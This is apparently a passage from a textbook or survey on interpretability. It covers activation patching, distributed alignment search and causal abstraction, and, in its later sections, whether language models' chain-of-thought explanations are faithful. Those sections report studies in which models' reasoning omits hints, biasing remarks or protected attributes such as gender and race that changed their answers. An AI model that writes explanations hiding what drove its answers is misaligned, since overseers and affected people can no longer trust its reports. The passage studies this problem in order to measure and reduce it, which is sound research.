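A concept such as gender rarely occupies a whole activation vector, so researchers often patch only one direction in it, or a few directions together (a subspace). They may search for the direction that makes the patch work best. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) shows that a patch along such a direction can succeed through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

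Patching an activation can change the output even when nothing in that activation normally contributes to the behaviour being studied. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for prompts about women and −1 for prompts about men, but it has no effect on the later layers. The second is always 0, but changing it would affect the later layers. Neither number contributes to the model's handling of gender. Now take a prompt about a man, with activation (−1, 0), and replace its component along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 with the component from a prompt about a woman, with activation (1, 0). The two activations differ by 2/√2 = √2 along the diagonal, so the patch adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1). The result is (0, 1), and the output changes because the second number is no longer 0.

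The patch uses a difference that has no effect on the later layers to switch on a number that otherwise never varies. The patch does change the output, but the claim that the model stores gender in this direction and uses it is false.

Two checks would show that the result in this example is misleading. The first is to patch the whole activation, which gives (1, 0) and has no effect. It would be odd for part of a patch to work when the whole does not. The second is to remove the part of the direction that the next layer ignores. This leaves only the second number, which is the same for both prompts, so patching it has no effect.

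In a reply to the paper, Wu and colleagues questioned whether successful patches commonly use the wrong pathway in practice. Settling this would require knowing which successful patches did so, and nobody knows that for an ordinary network.

### Activations that never occur naturally

The number that switched on in this example is part of a wider problem. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that replacing individual numbers in an activation will eventually produce combinations that the network never produces by itself. In the simplest case, the natural activations for one class fill a disc of radius r around a centre. Take one activation that lies u away from the centre and another that lies v away, and combine the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other. The result falls outside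 the disc whenever

u₁² + v₂² > r².

With u = (r, 0) and v = (0, r), the patched point is (r, r), which lies √2r (about 1.41r) from the centre. The same happens with almost every other shape. The only exception is a box whose sides are parallel to the axes, because it contains every combination of its points' coordinates. A patched point outside the shape is the internal counterpart of the impossible inputs that marginal Shapley values require.

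Grant and colleagues then measured how far three common techniques move activations from natural ones: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS uses training to find a subspace in which patches produce the outputs a hypothesis predicts, and researchers use it mainly to match a network to an algorithm, the subject of the next section. With all three techniques, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than natural activations are from each other.

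This can be harmless. If the later layers ignore the unusual part of an activation, the output is the same as without it. But Grant and colleagues also give a small network in which it matters. Its natural activations are

- class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0)
- class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1).

One unit in the next layer calculates x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ and outputs 0 if the result isn't positive. It outputs 0 for all four activations, so it doesn't affect any natural decision. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the unit outputs 0.5, and this alone makes the network answer "A". Adding it to the second class B activation also produces "A", but through a unit that class A inputs normally activate. The intervention worked both times, but only the second result is evidence of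 how the network normally recognises class A.

An unnatural state can also have effects that the test doesn't detect. With the patched activation, an extended version of the same network gives the expected answer in some contexts and an unrelated third answer in others.

### Detecting a success by the wrong route

One safeguard is to measure how far the patched activation lies from natural ones. Nadaf's software does this and labels a patch suspicious if it is far from natural activations and has a large effect. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether distance identifies misleading patches.

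Liu and Chen planted extra pathways in four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' normal answers stayed the same, but an unnatural activation could trigger them. They then made about 1.4 million interventions meant to change the answer, on tasks such as choosing "he" or "she" after "The king from Paris said that". Whenever an intervention changed the answer, they switched the planted pathways off. If the new answer disappeared, the intervention had worked through those pathways rather than the ones the model normally uses.

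The table shows how well several detectors separated these cases from the other successes. A detector's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong-route success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is chance level. Each range covers the four models and two tasks.

| Detector | Some neurons leave their normal range | Every neuron stays within its normal range |
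|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Distance adjusted for normal variation (Mahalanobis) | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Holding later neurons to their normal ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| The same, after moving activations towards similar natural ones | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance often performed worse than chance. Liu and Chen suggest this is because a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger change.

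The last two rows show Liu and Chen's own method, which records the range of each later neuron in natural runs that give the same answer, then repeats the intervention while keeping every neuron within its range. If much of the preference for the new answer vanishes, the intervention's success depended on unnatural activity. High scores in the middle column are unsurprising because the pathways there produce exactly what the method is designed to detect, and Liu and Chen treat that column as a sanity check. The right-hand column is the real test because only the combination of values is unusual in those pathways. No detector was reliable on them across all models and tasks.

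Methods that search for a direction were especially likely to go wrong. On the pronoun task, when DAS was free to use the more visible kind of planted pathway, those pathways supplied most of the decision in 81% to 100% of its successes. A high success rate for a direction found by search is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that direction.

Both papers offer partial remedies. Grant and colleagues added a training penalty that keeps altered activations close to natural ones with the intended meaning. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a mild penalty reduced the divergence without making DAS less accurate. They warn, however, that a smaller divergence can still trigger a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen penalised unnatural activity in the later layers. On the pronoun task in GPT-2, this cut the share of successes that relied mainly on the more visible pathways from nearly all to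 under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. They haven't tested their penalty on larger models.

Planted pathways show what can happen but don't measure how often it does. When Liu and Chen applied their detector to the original models, it flagged at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions. They also barred DAS from using the direction it had first found and the direction in which activations varied most. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, DAS still succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, and the detector flagged none of these successes. That fits Wu and colleagues' view that the genuine signal spans more than a few directions, so a second working direction needn't be an illusion. In Qwen2.5-7B, though, the same restricted search produced 154 successes on a grammar task, and the detector flagged 49 of them.

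On balance, this favours Wu and colleagues on standard interventions and conspicuous pathways. The rest of the dispute remains open because, in the models with planted pathways, the same check detected at most 2.6% of the interventions that succeeded through the wrong pathway while keeping every neuron within its normal range.

### Steering with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder provides a list of internal features, and a researcher can intervene on these like any other part of a network. Turning a feature up to influence the output is called steering. Suppose a feature is labelled "Paris", and turning it up makes a model mention Paris in answers about cooking. This shows that the output responds to the feature at that strength on those prompts, but not that the model uses the feature when it answers ordinary questions about France.

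Grant and colleagues note that some experiments multiply the value of an internal feature by as much as 15, which may well take the network into a state it never reaches naturally. The autoencoder's reconstruction is also imperfect, so substituting it for the original activation can change the output even before any steering. A fair comparison is therefore between the steered and unsteered reconstructions.

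Turning an internal feature off where it is normally active tests whether the model depends on it. Mueller observes that zero is a more natural replacement value for internal features than for most activations, because these features are usually at zero. Mueller's advice to test in both directions also applies here. If raising the "Paris" feature makes the model produce the word, and removing the feature on questions about France makes the answers worse, there is much stronger evidence that the model uses it. If removing it has no effect, the model may not use it, or another internal feature may serve the same function.

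Neither test confirms the description. Mueller imagines two components that help a model predict the names of countries, one that detects geographical terms and another that detects political ones. Their effects could be almost identical on a narrow set of prompts, and only more varied prompts would distinguish them. The list of internal features also depends on the autoencoder, including how many features it can learn, so the absence of a "Paris" feature wouldn't show that the network doesn't represent the city.

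How much unnatural activity matters depends on the purpose. Liu and Chen note that it may be acceptable if the claim is only that a subspace is sufficient to control the behaviour. A developer who wants a model to stop mentioning Paris can check whether steering achieves that on a wide range of prompts, whatever mechanism produces the effect. An auditor who wants to know why the model mentioned Paris needs evidence about the mechanism that led to the mention.

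## Claiming that a network carries out a given algorithm

Patching can show that a component matters without showing what it computes. Researchers sometimes want to make the more ambitious claim that a network's components carry out a particular series of steps. Causal abstraction is the main theory for testing such claims.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Suppose a network takes three whole numbers, a, b and c, and returns their sum. We suspect that it does this in two steps:

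- S = a + b
- output = S + c

These equations form a small structural causal model, usually called the high-level model. The network is a much larger causal model of the same task, so we need a map that translates its activations into values of S. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) defines such a map by giving each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables and a rule for converting their values. Some low-level variables can remain unassigned. In the simplest case, one neuron always equals 10 × (a + b), and the map divides it by 10 to get S.

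The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if intervening and then translating always gives the same result as translating and then intervening:

translate(network after the intervention) = algorithm after the translated intervention.

For example, suppose we set the neuron to 90 while c is 3. This translates to do(S = 9) in the algorithm, which then outputs 9 + 3 = 12, so the network should also output 12. Comparing ordinary outputs is a much weaker test, because any network that adds correctly passes it, whatever steps it takes.

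Geiger and colleagues describe many other methods in the same terms, including activation patching, sparse autoencoders and steering.

### Interchange interventions

In practice, researchers usually run the test as an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with a prediction attached:

1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
2. Run it on a source input, (4, 5, 9), and save the neuron that we think holds S. It outputs 18.
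3. Run the base input again with the saved value in that neuron.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm. S is 4 + 5 = 9 and c is still 3, so the hypothesis predicts an output of 12.

Other outputs would count against the hypothesis:

| What the neuron contributes to the sum | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| a + b | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 |
| a only | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| b + c | 1 + 5 + 9 = 15 |
| Nothing | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |

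A single pair of inputs can be misleading. If the source had been (4, 5, 6), a neuron holding b + c would also have given 12, because 1 + 5 + 6 = 12. Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. If 930 of 1,000 swaps match, the IIA is 93%. On a yes-or-no task, guessing would give about 50%.

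### Searching for the right direction

A network may spread S over several neurons. Suppose two neurons hold

h₁ = 0.6S − 0.8c and h₂ = 0.8S + 0.6c.

Swapping either neuron alone gives 6.24 or 17.76, not 12. But 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ equals S, and swapping along that direction gives exactly 12.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which the previous section mentioned, finds such directions by training:

1. Multiply the layer's activations by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects them without stretching them.
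2. Replace a fixed number of the new coordinates with their values from the source run.
3. Reverse the rotation and let the network finish.
4. Adjust the matrix, but not the network, to bring the output closer to the algorithm's prediction.
5. After many repetitions, measure the IIA on swaps that weren't part of the training.

A high success rate is weak evidence that the network uses these directions, as with other directions found by search. The strength of the evidence depends on which maps the search can choose from.

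### A theorem about unrestricted maps

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a linear map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any reversible map is allowed, researchers can align any algorithm for a task with any network that solves it. The theorem covers interventions whose values come from real runs, as in the example above, and it has five assumptions:

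- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for text and digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
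- The network solves the task.

The proof constructs the map one layer at a time. It first gives each activation that occurs in a real run new coordinates, any one of which is enough to identify the activation. This is possible because there are only countably many such activations but uncountably many numbers to label them with. Since no two inputs share an activation, each coordinate also determines the input and therefore the value of every variable in the algorithm.

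A swap combines coordinates from two runs. If the combination doesn't match any activation from a real run, the map can translate it back into any unused activation. The proof chooses one that makes the rest of the network produce the output the algorithm would give.

In our example, one coordinate identifies the source (4, 5, 9), so S is 9, and another identifies the base (1, 2, 3), so c is 3. The map turns this combination into an activation that makes the network output 12. The sum 9 + 3 was calculated when the map was constructed, and the network only had to produce the result, so the match is not evidence of how the network adds.

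The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random parameters almost surely meet the second, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail, because some language models can't produce every token, but this seems rare in practice.

### Aligning networks that can't do the task

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists but does not show that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map. With the identity map, they left the neurons as they are and searched for the best ones to swap. The linear map is the one DAS uses. The non-linear map is a reversible neural network.

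The experiments used two main tasks. In the first, a small network received four lists of numbers and had to answer "true" if both pairs of lists matched or neither did. The main algorithm tested on this task checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. The second was the "John and Mary" task, with Pythia language models of four sizes. The algorithm for this task first determines whether the giver was named first or second, and then outputs the other name.

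| Network and algorithm | Identity map | Linear map | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained list network, checking both pairs | Generally the lowest IIA | Much lower in the third layer than earlier | Nearly perfect in every layer |
| Trained list network, copying the first list | About 50% | About 50% | About 50% |
| Untrained list network, checking both pairs | Not stated | Lower, rising with training | Over 80% |
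| Trained Pythia (410 million parameters) | Not stated | Close to perfect | Nearly perfect |
| Untrained Pythia | Not stated | Not close to perfect | 100% |

An untrained network has random parameters, so it has not learned any algorithm for the task. The two smallest Pythia models never learned the task even after full training, but the non-linear maps still aligned them with the algorithm, though less accurately than before training. The theorem doesn't cover these results because it assumes that the network solves the task. That assumption matters when there is no swap, because the map then has no effect on the output. Every test here included a swap, which is probably why the map could supply answers that the network couldn't.

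The results for copying the first list show that real maps are less powerful than the one in the proof. When trained on 1.28 million examples, the non-linear map stayed below 55% accuracy even on those examples. When trained on only 1,000, it exceeded 99%, so the map was probably too small to fit the full set.

### Restricting the map

One response is to allow only simple maps. In Pythia, the IIA of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while that of an eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect throughout. This makes the linear result look more informative, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify that intuition formally. The IIA of linear maps also sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

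Even when a linear match is perfect, the network may not follow the algorithm's steps. Suppose a network adds all three numbers at once and stores the total in one neuron, which the output copies. A second neuron holds a + b − c, but the output ignores it. Half the sum of the two neurons' values is a + b, and swapping along that direction gives the predicted output every time. In our test, the neurons change from (6, 0) to (12, 6), and the output is 12. A check for unnatural activations would not detect the problem, because the network also produces (12, 6) for the input (4, 5, 3). The IIA is 100%, but the network does not calculate a + b on the way to the total.

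*Parasite Features* (2026) reports a similar problem in experiments, where linear maps combined causally unrelated features to imitate the variable in the hypothesis. The risk was greater with more flexible maps, one of which made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. A forum post, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, argues that the problem is in the definition itself, and gives a small example of an explanation that satisfies the definition but misdescribes the computation.

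A second safeguard is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to train it. In the main Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, they could no longer align the untrained model, but the trained model still had perfect IIA with the non-linear map and fairly high IIA with the linear map.

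This is strong evidence that the untrained model's perfect score depended on familiar names. But success on new inputs isn't always enough. In the list task, the non-linear map still exceeded 80% on the untrained network when tested on newly generated random numbers. A researcher who reports a high IIA should therefore also report the IIA for an untrained copy of the network, using the same kind of map and the same held-out inputs.

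Researchers could also look for independent evidence that networks store variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) states that nobody had yet found causal variables with non-linear representations in a pretrained large language model. Researchers have found them in smaller networks, including recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. Sutter and colleagues consider the evidence against linearity stronger, and cite work showing that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because a linear map can pick out the plane containing the circle even though no single direction captures it.

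The lack of known examples is also weaker evidence than it seems, because most researchers search with linear maps, which are poorly suited to finding non-linear variables. A failed linear search therefore does not show that a variable is absent. *Parasite Features* recommends trying more flexible maps when simple ones fail, despite the added risk of false matches.

### Many explanations that pass the same tests

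Restricting the map doesn't guarantee that only one algorithm fits. Suppose a network keeps a, b and c in three separate neurons and then adds them in one step. Replacing the values of the first two neurons with their values from another input gives the output predicted by "add a and b first". Doing the same to the last two gives the output predicted by "add b and c first". Both hypotheses have an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, but the network computes neither intermediate sum.

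Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted such alternatives in networks small enough to search thoroughly. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways. For instance, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

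They started one search from circuits, looking for parts of the network that computed XOR correctly with everything else removed, and then for logical steps that fitted the neurons' activations. They started the other from algorithms and looked for groups of neurons with perfect IIA.

| Search | What passed |
|---|---|
| Circuits | 85 circuits with no errors |
| Interpretations of those circuits | 535.8 per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total |
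| Places to locate two chosen algorithms | 159 mappings with a perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm |

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm search. These medians leave out networks with no valid explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

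The counts include explanations that differ only slightly, such as two circuits that share all but one neuron, so they don't measure how many fundamentally different explanations are possible. They do show that passing these tests isn't evidence that an explanation is the only one. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't identify a unique explanation either.

It's unclear how far this applies to large language models. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four tasks, and language models learn far more than that. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why it would.

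### Claiming a class of explanations

If the tests can't single out one explanation, researchers can claim only what the surviving explanations have in common. Joshi and colleagues call a set of hypotheses that the available experiments can't distinguish an equivalence class. Their analogy is two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. For the network that stores a, b and c separately, the swaps support the claim that the output depends on the sum of the three numbers, but they don't show the order of addition. Inspecting the connections would show that the network adds them in one step.

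Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to work with such classes directly. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This makes it possible to ask whether two networks share an interpretation without saying what it is:

1. Make variants of each network by changing components that don't affect the behaviour.
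2. Compare the activations of a network with those of its own variant and with those of the other network, allowing for linear transformations.
3. Repeat this many times, starting from each network in turn. The score is 1 if a network's own variant is the closer match only half the time, and 0 if it always is.

Sun and Toneva tested this on networks that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same solution had high scores. The average score was 0.43 for pairs with different sorting solutions and 0.01 for pairs with one sorting and one counting solution.

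They also compared language models on the "John and Mary" task, for which earlier studies had found different circuits in the GPT-2 and Pythia families. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If a small and a large Pythia model have the same interpretation, researchers could study the small one and apply the result to both.

The method still depends on correctly identifying which components don't matter, and for the language models that information came from earlier ablation studies. It also compares activations linearly, so its results still depend on how networks store information. A high score supports the claim that two models solve the task in the same way, but it doesn't identify the algorithm they use.

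## Explanations that a language model writes itself

A language model can also explain its outputs in ordinary words. A developer may have it reason step by step before it answers (chain-of-thought reasoning), or a user may ask for its reasons afterwards. The model produces these explanations one token at a time, like any other text, even though they look like reports of how it reached its answer.

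Someone who relies on an explanation that a model writes may be claiming that the text helped to produce the answer, or that it accurately names what influenced the answer. The text can help to produce the answer if it comes first, because each token the model writes becomes part of its input for the next one. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, call a text with a causal role "causally faithful" and an accurate one "explanatorily faithful". Many papers call both "faithful".

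A language model's explanation can correctly state the reason for an answer without having helped cause that answer, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a bank's language model refuses an applicant because of her savings and, when she asks why, replies that her savings were too low. The reply is accurate, but it came after the decision, so it can't have caused it. Now suppose a prompt contains a multiple-choice question and the remark "My teacher thinks the answer is B". The remark leads the model to write a plausible argument for B, and the argument leads it to answer B. The argument helped cause the answer, because deleting it would change the answer, but it doesn't mention the teacher's opinion, which is why the model argued for B.

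### Whether the reasoning produced the answer

To test for a causal role, researchers treat the text like an internal component. They change it and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran early experiments of this kind on a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They altered the reasoning in four ways:

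- cutting it off after each sentence and asking for the answer;
- inserting a mistake and letting the model continue from there;
- replacing it with rows of dots, in case the extra computation was all that helped;
- having a language model reword it, in case the exact wording carried hidden information.

In one question, 30% of a population owned a television, and 24% of those people owned at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning, the model calculated 6% instead of 7.2% and chose a wrong option.

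The reasoning changed the answer to more than 60% of the algebra problems, but to fewer than 10% of the questions in three elementary science sets. The dots didn't improve accuracy, and rewording the reasoning made little difference. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the larger model, probably because the larger one could often answer without reasoning.

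These models are several generations old, and their reasoning was only about four sentences long, but later findings are consistent with this. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it for the task, and that models often keep writing long after the answer is fixed. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) summarises research in which the written reasoning mattered more on problems that required more computation and in models trained specifically to reason.

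An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the text played no part, because the model may have had two routes to that answer, one through the text and one without it. This is another case of overdetermination. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also distinguishes needing the text from being constrained by it. A model might answer correctly without any reasoning text, yet follow a mistaken step in the text to a wrong answer.

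### Whether the text mentions a planted cue

To test whether a model's explanation of its answer is accurate, researchers need to know what influenced the answer, so they often introduce an influence deliberately. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues put biased examples into prompts. According to Lanham and colleagues, the models' answers followed the bias, but the reasoning they generated contained other justifications.

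*CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, measures how often a model's reasoning acknowledges the influence of a hint that changed its answer. The researchers start with questions that the model answers correctly, then add a hint that suggests a wrong answer. If 50 of 200 answers switch to the suggested one, and the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence in 10 of those 50, the score is 10/50, or 20%. The other 150 questions don't count because the hint had no visible effect on them.

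In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested models with six kinds of hint and found that the models often acknowledged a hint in fewer than 20% of the cases where they had used it. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, training that rewarded good outcomes raised this rate at first, but it soon levelled off. Chen and colleagues concluded that reading a model's reasoning can reveal undesirable behaviour but can't rule it out.

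If adding a misleading hint changes a model's answer, but the model's explanation doesn't mention the hint, that is strong evidence that such explanations can omit a real cause. It doesn't show how often ordinary explanations are wrong, because they seldom involve a misleading hint.

### Correlating influence with mention

If a test counts only the cases where an edit changed the answer, an explanation that repeats the whole prompt gets a perfect score, because it mentions every influence. Siegel and colleagues therefore also count how often explanations mention edits that made no difference. The following table gives invented results for 100 edits to a model's input.

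| | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edit changed the answer | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| The edit did not change the answer | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 32 | 68 | 100 |

The explanations mention 60% of the edits that mattered and 25% of those that didn't. The phi coefficient, which is the correlation between two yes-or-no variables, is

φ = (12 × 60 − 8 × 20) / √(20 × 80 × 32 × 68) ≈ 0.30.

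A value of 1 would mean that the explanations mentioned exactly the edits that mattered. Explanations that mention every edit, or mention edits at random, would get a value of 0.

Phi also depends on the share of edits that change the answer. If the two rates stayed at 60% and 25% but only 2% of edits changed the answer, phi would fall to about 0.11. On one dataset, only 1.4% of Siegel and colleagues' edits changed the answers of Qwen 2.5 72B. When so few edits change the answer, needless mentions lower phi much more than omissions do, so short explanations score better. Siegel and colleagues propose another measure that depends only on the two rates and also allows for explanations of different lengths. For the rates in the table, it gives 0.5 + (0.60 − 0.25)/2 = 0.675, where 0.5 is the lowest possible score.

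A measure can also give a misleadingly high score when few edits change the model's answer. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that counts an edit as a failure only if it changes the answer and the explanation doesn't mention it. The data in the table would score 92% on this measure. To address this problem, the paper also reports the share of answer-changing edits that the explanations mention, which is 60% for the same data.

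Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models by inserting random adjectives and adverbs into their inputs. In one example, a model read that a man was sweeping the ground while someone entered a building, and had to judge whether the man was outdoors. Calling the building "greyish" changed the judgement from undecided to yes, but the explanation mentioned only the sweeping. Larger models within each family had more accurate explanations. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models depended less on their reasoning. Both findings can hold, because a model can accurately describe what influenced its answer without needing the description to reach that answer.

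Phi leaves out a good deal:

- A word counts as mentioned even if the explanation denies that it mattered, or gives the wrong reason why it did.
- A paraphrase of the word may not count.
- The test covers only what the researchers inserted, one edit at a time, so it can miss factors that matter only in combination.
- Omitting a stray adverb counts the same as omitting an applicant's race.

The last point matters most for decisions about people. Siegel and colleagues warn that tests on ordinary tasks could overestimate faithfulness if models tend to leave out the influences people would object to. They cite a study of eight models on tasks such as hiring and loan approval. It found that gender, race and religion had effects that the models' explanations didn't mention.

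### Training for accurate explanations

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, used the comparison of influence and mention as a training reward. Two models with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, earned a point when their explanation mentioned an edit that had changed the answer or left out one that hadn't. The explanations in the table above would earn 72 points, but explanations that never mentioned an edit would earn 80. The researchers therefore balanced their data so that half of the edits changed the answer.

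For inserted words, phi rose from near zero to 0.54 in Llama and 0.40 in Qwen. For remarks such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", the paper reports 0.66 and 0.61, but it gives the same two figures for a different training method, so one pair may be a mistake. That method trained the models only to say whether an edit had changed their decision. They became much better at this, but their explanations still omitted the influence, so detecting an influence and disclosing it seem to be separate skills.

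The gains carried over to new tasks better than to new kinds of edit. After training on inserted words, Llama reached only 0.18 on the biasing remarks, and Qwen showed no comparable transfer. Cheah and colleagues had labelled which edits mattered before training began, and they acknowledge that some of the gain may have come from the models' decisions shifting to fit those labels. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes the broader point that training on one measure of faithfulness may not improve another.

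### Whether an explanation helps to predict the model

If an explanation reveals what a model's decisions depend on, it should help an observer to predict what the model will do in similar cases. This property is called simulatability. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, prefer it to planted cues because newer models fall for the cues less often, which leaves fewer failures to count. Their test works as follows:

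1. A model answers a question about one case and explains its answer.
2. A second model sees the case, the answer and a similar case that differs in one or two features. It predicts the first model's answer to the similar case.
3. The second model predicts again with the explanation in view.
4. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

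For example, if accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the score is 0.06/0.20, or 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. Explanations improved predictions for every model, with average scores ranging from 11% to 37%. The average score was 43% for diagnosing diabetes but 6% for moral dilemmas.

They then replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that other models lack. But the substitutes still provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of it seems to come from reasons any capable model could give for the answer.

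Between about 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predicting models. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the genders, GPT-5.2 swerved into the men.

Better prediction is only indirect evidence about causes. The similar cases came from real data, so an explanation that names savings could help predict decisions that really depend on income.

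### Comparing the text with the network's internals

Some researchers look for the explanation's content inside the network. In *NeuroFaith*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) used two-step questions, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from. If the explanation named Ingmar Bergman, they checked whether they could decode his name from the activations. For correctly answered questions, they could decode the intermediate answer in 48% to 69% of cases, depending on the model. As with other decoding results, this doesn't show that the model used the information, and a failure to decode it may be due to the decoder.

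In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran five models on each question with and without written reasoning. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the internal features active at the answer in both runs, then intervened by removing these shared features from the run without reasoning. This made that run's answer less probable, while removing the same number of other features had almost no effect.

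The amount of overlap was a poor guide to the size of this effect. A large effect was only 8% more likely when overlap was high than overall. In the examples that Wang and colleagues examined closely, the written reasoning also left out some of the shared features that mattered. They included only questions that a model answered the same way with and without reasoning, so their results don't cover the cases where reasoning changed the answer and its causal role is clearest.

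### Why the favourable and unfavourable results can both be right

An explanation can improve predictions on average and still omit an important cause. Suppose a lender's model uses income, savings and nationality, but its explanation mentions only income and savings. An observer predicts the model's decisions on 100 altered applications. Ninety have different finances, and the other 10 differ only in nationality, which reverses the decision. The observer predicts 70 decisions correctly without the explanation and 90 with it, getting every financial case right and every nationality case wrong. The explanation therefore achieves (0.90 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70), or 67%, of the possible improvement.

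Planted cues test for omissions like this one, while prediction scores average over everything that varies in the data. A model can omit a factor without deliberately concealing it. When Mayne and colleagues had models predict people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common when the cases differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex or race. They also caution that an average may not be enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

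*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing tests don't suit self-explanations at all. A language model may answer the same prompt differently on different runs, and removing a comma can change its answer. It may also give the same answer after researchers delete the words that supposedly mattered, because it relies on what it learned in training.

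These are good reasons to add controls, but they don't make the tests worthless. Researchers can repeat each run, or switch off the random choice of words as Siegel and colleagues did, and they can compare a meaningful edit with trivial ones. If removing a comma changes the answer, the comma influenced it, and an explanation that omits this is incomplete. Herrewijnen and colleagues are more convincing when they say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. They also suggest treating explanations as arguments for a person to assess, but an argument can be worth considering even if it had nothing to do with the model's decision.

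Anthropic has acknowledged the difficulty too, writing in the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it did "not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness" (quoted by Mayne and colleagues). This statement predates newer models and several of the methods described here, so it may not reflect Anthropic's current practice.

A lender can check the reason a language model gives for a single decision by changing the input and rerunning the model, as with any other explanation. If the model names only an applicant's savings, the lender would still have to change her nationality in the input to find out whether nationality affected the decision, even though the explanation gave no reason to suspect it.

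## Testing whether an explanation is causally valid

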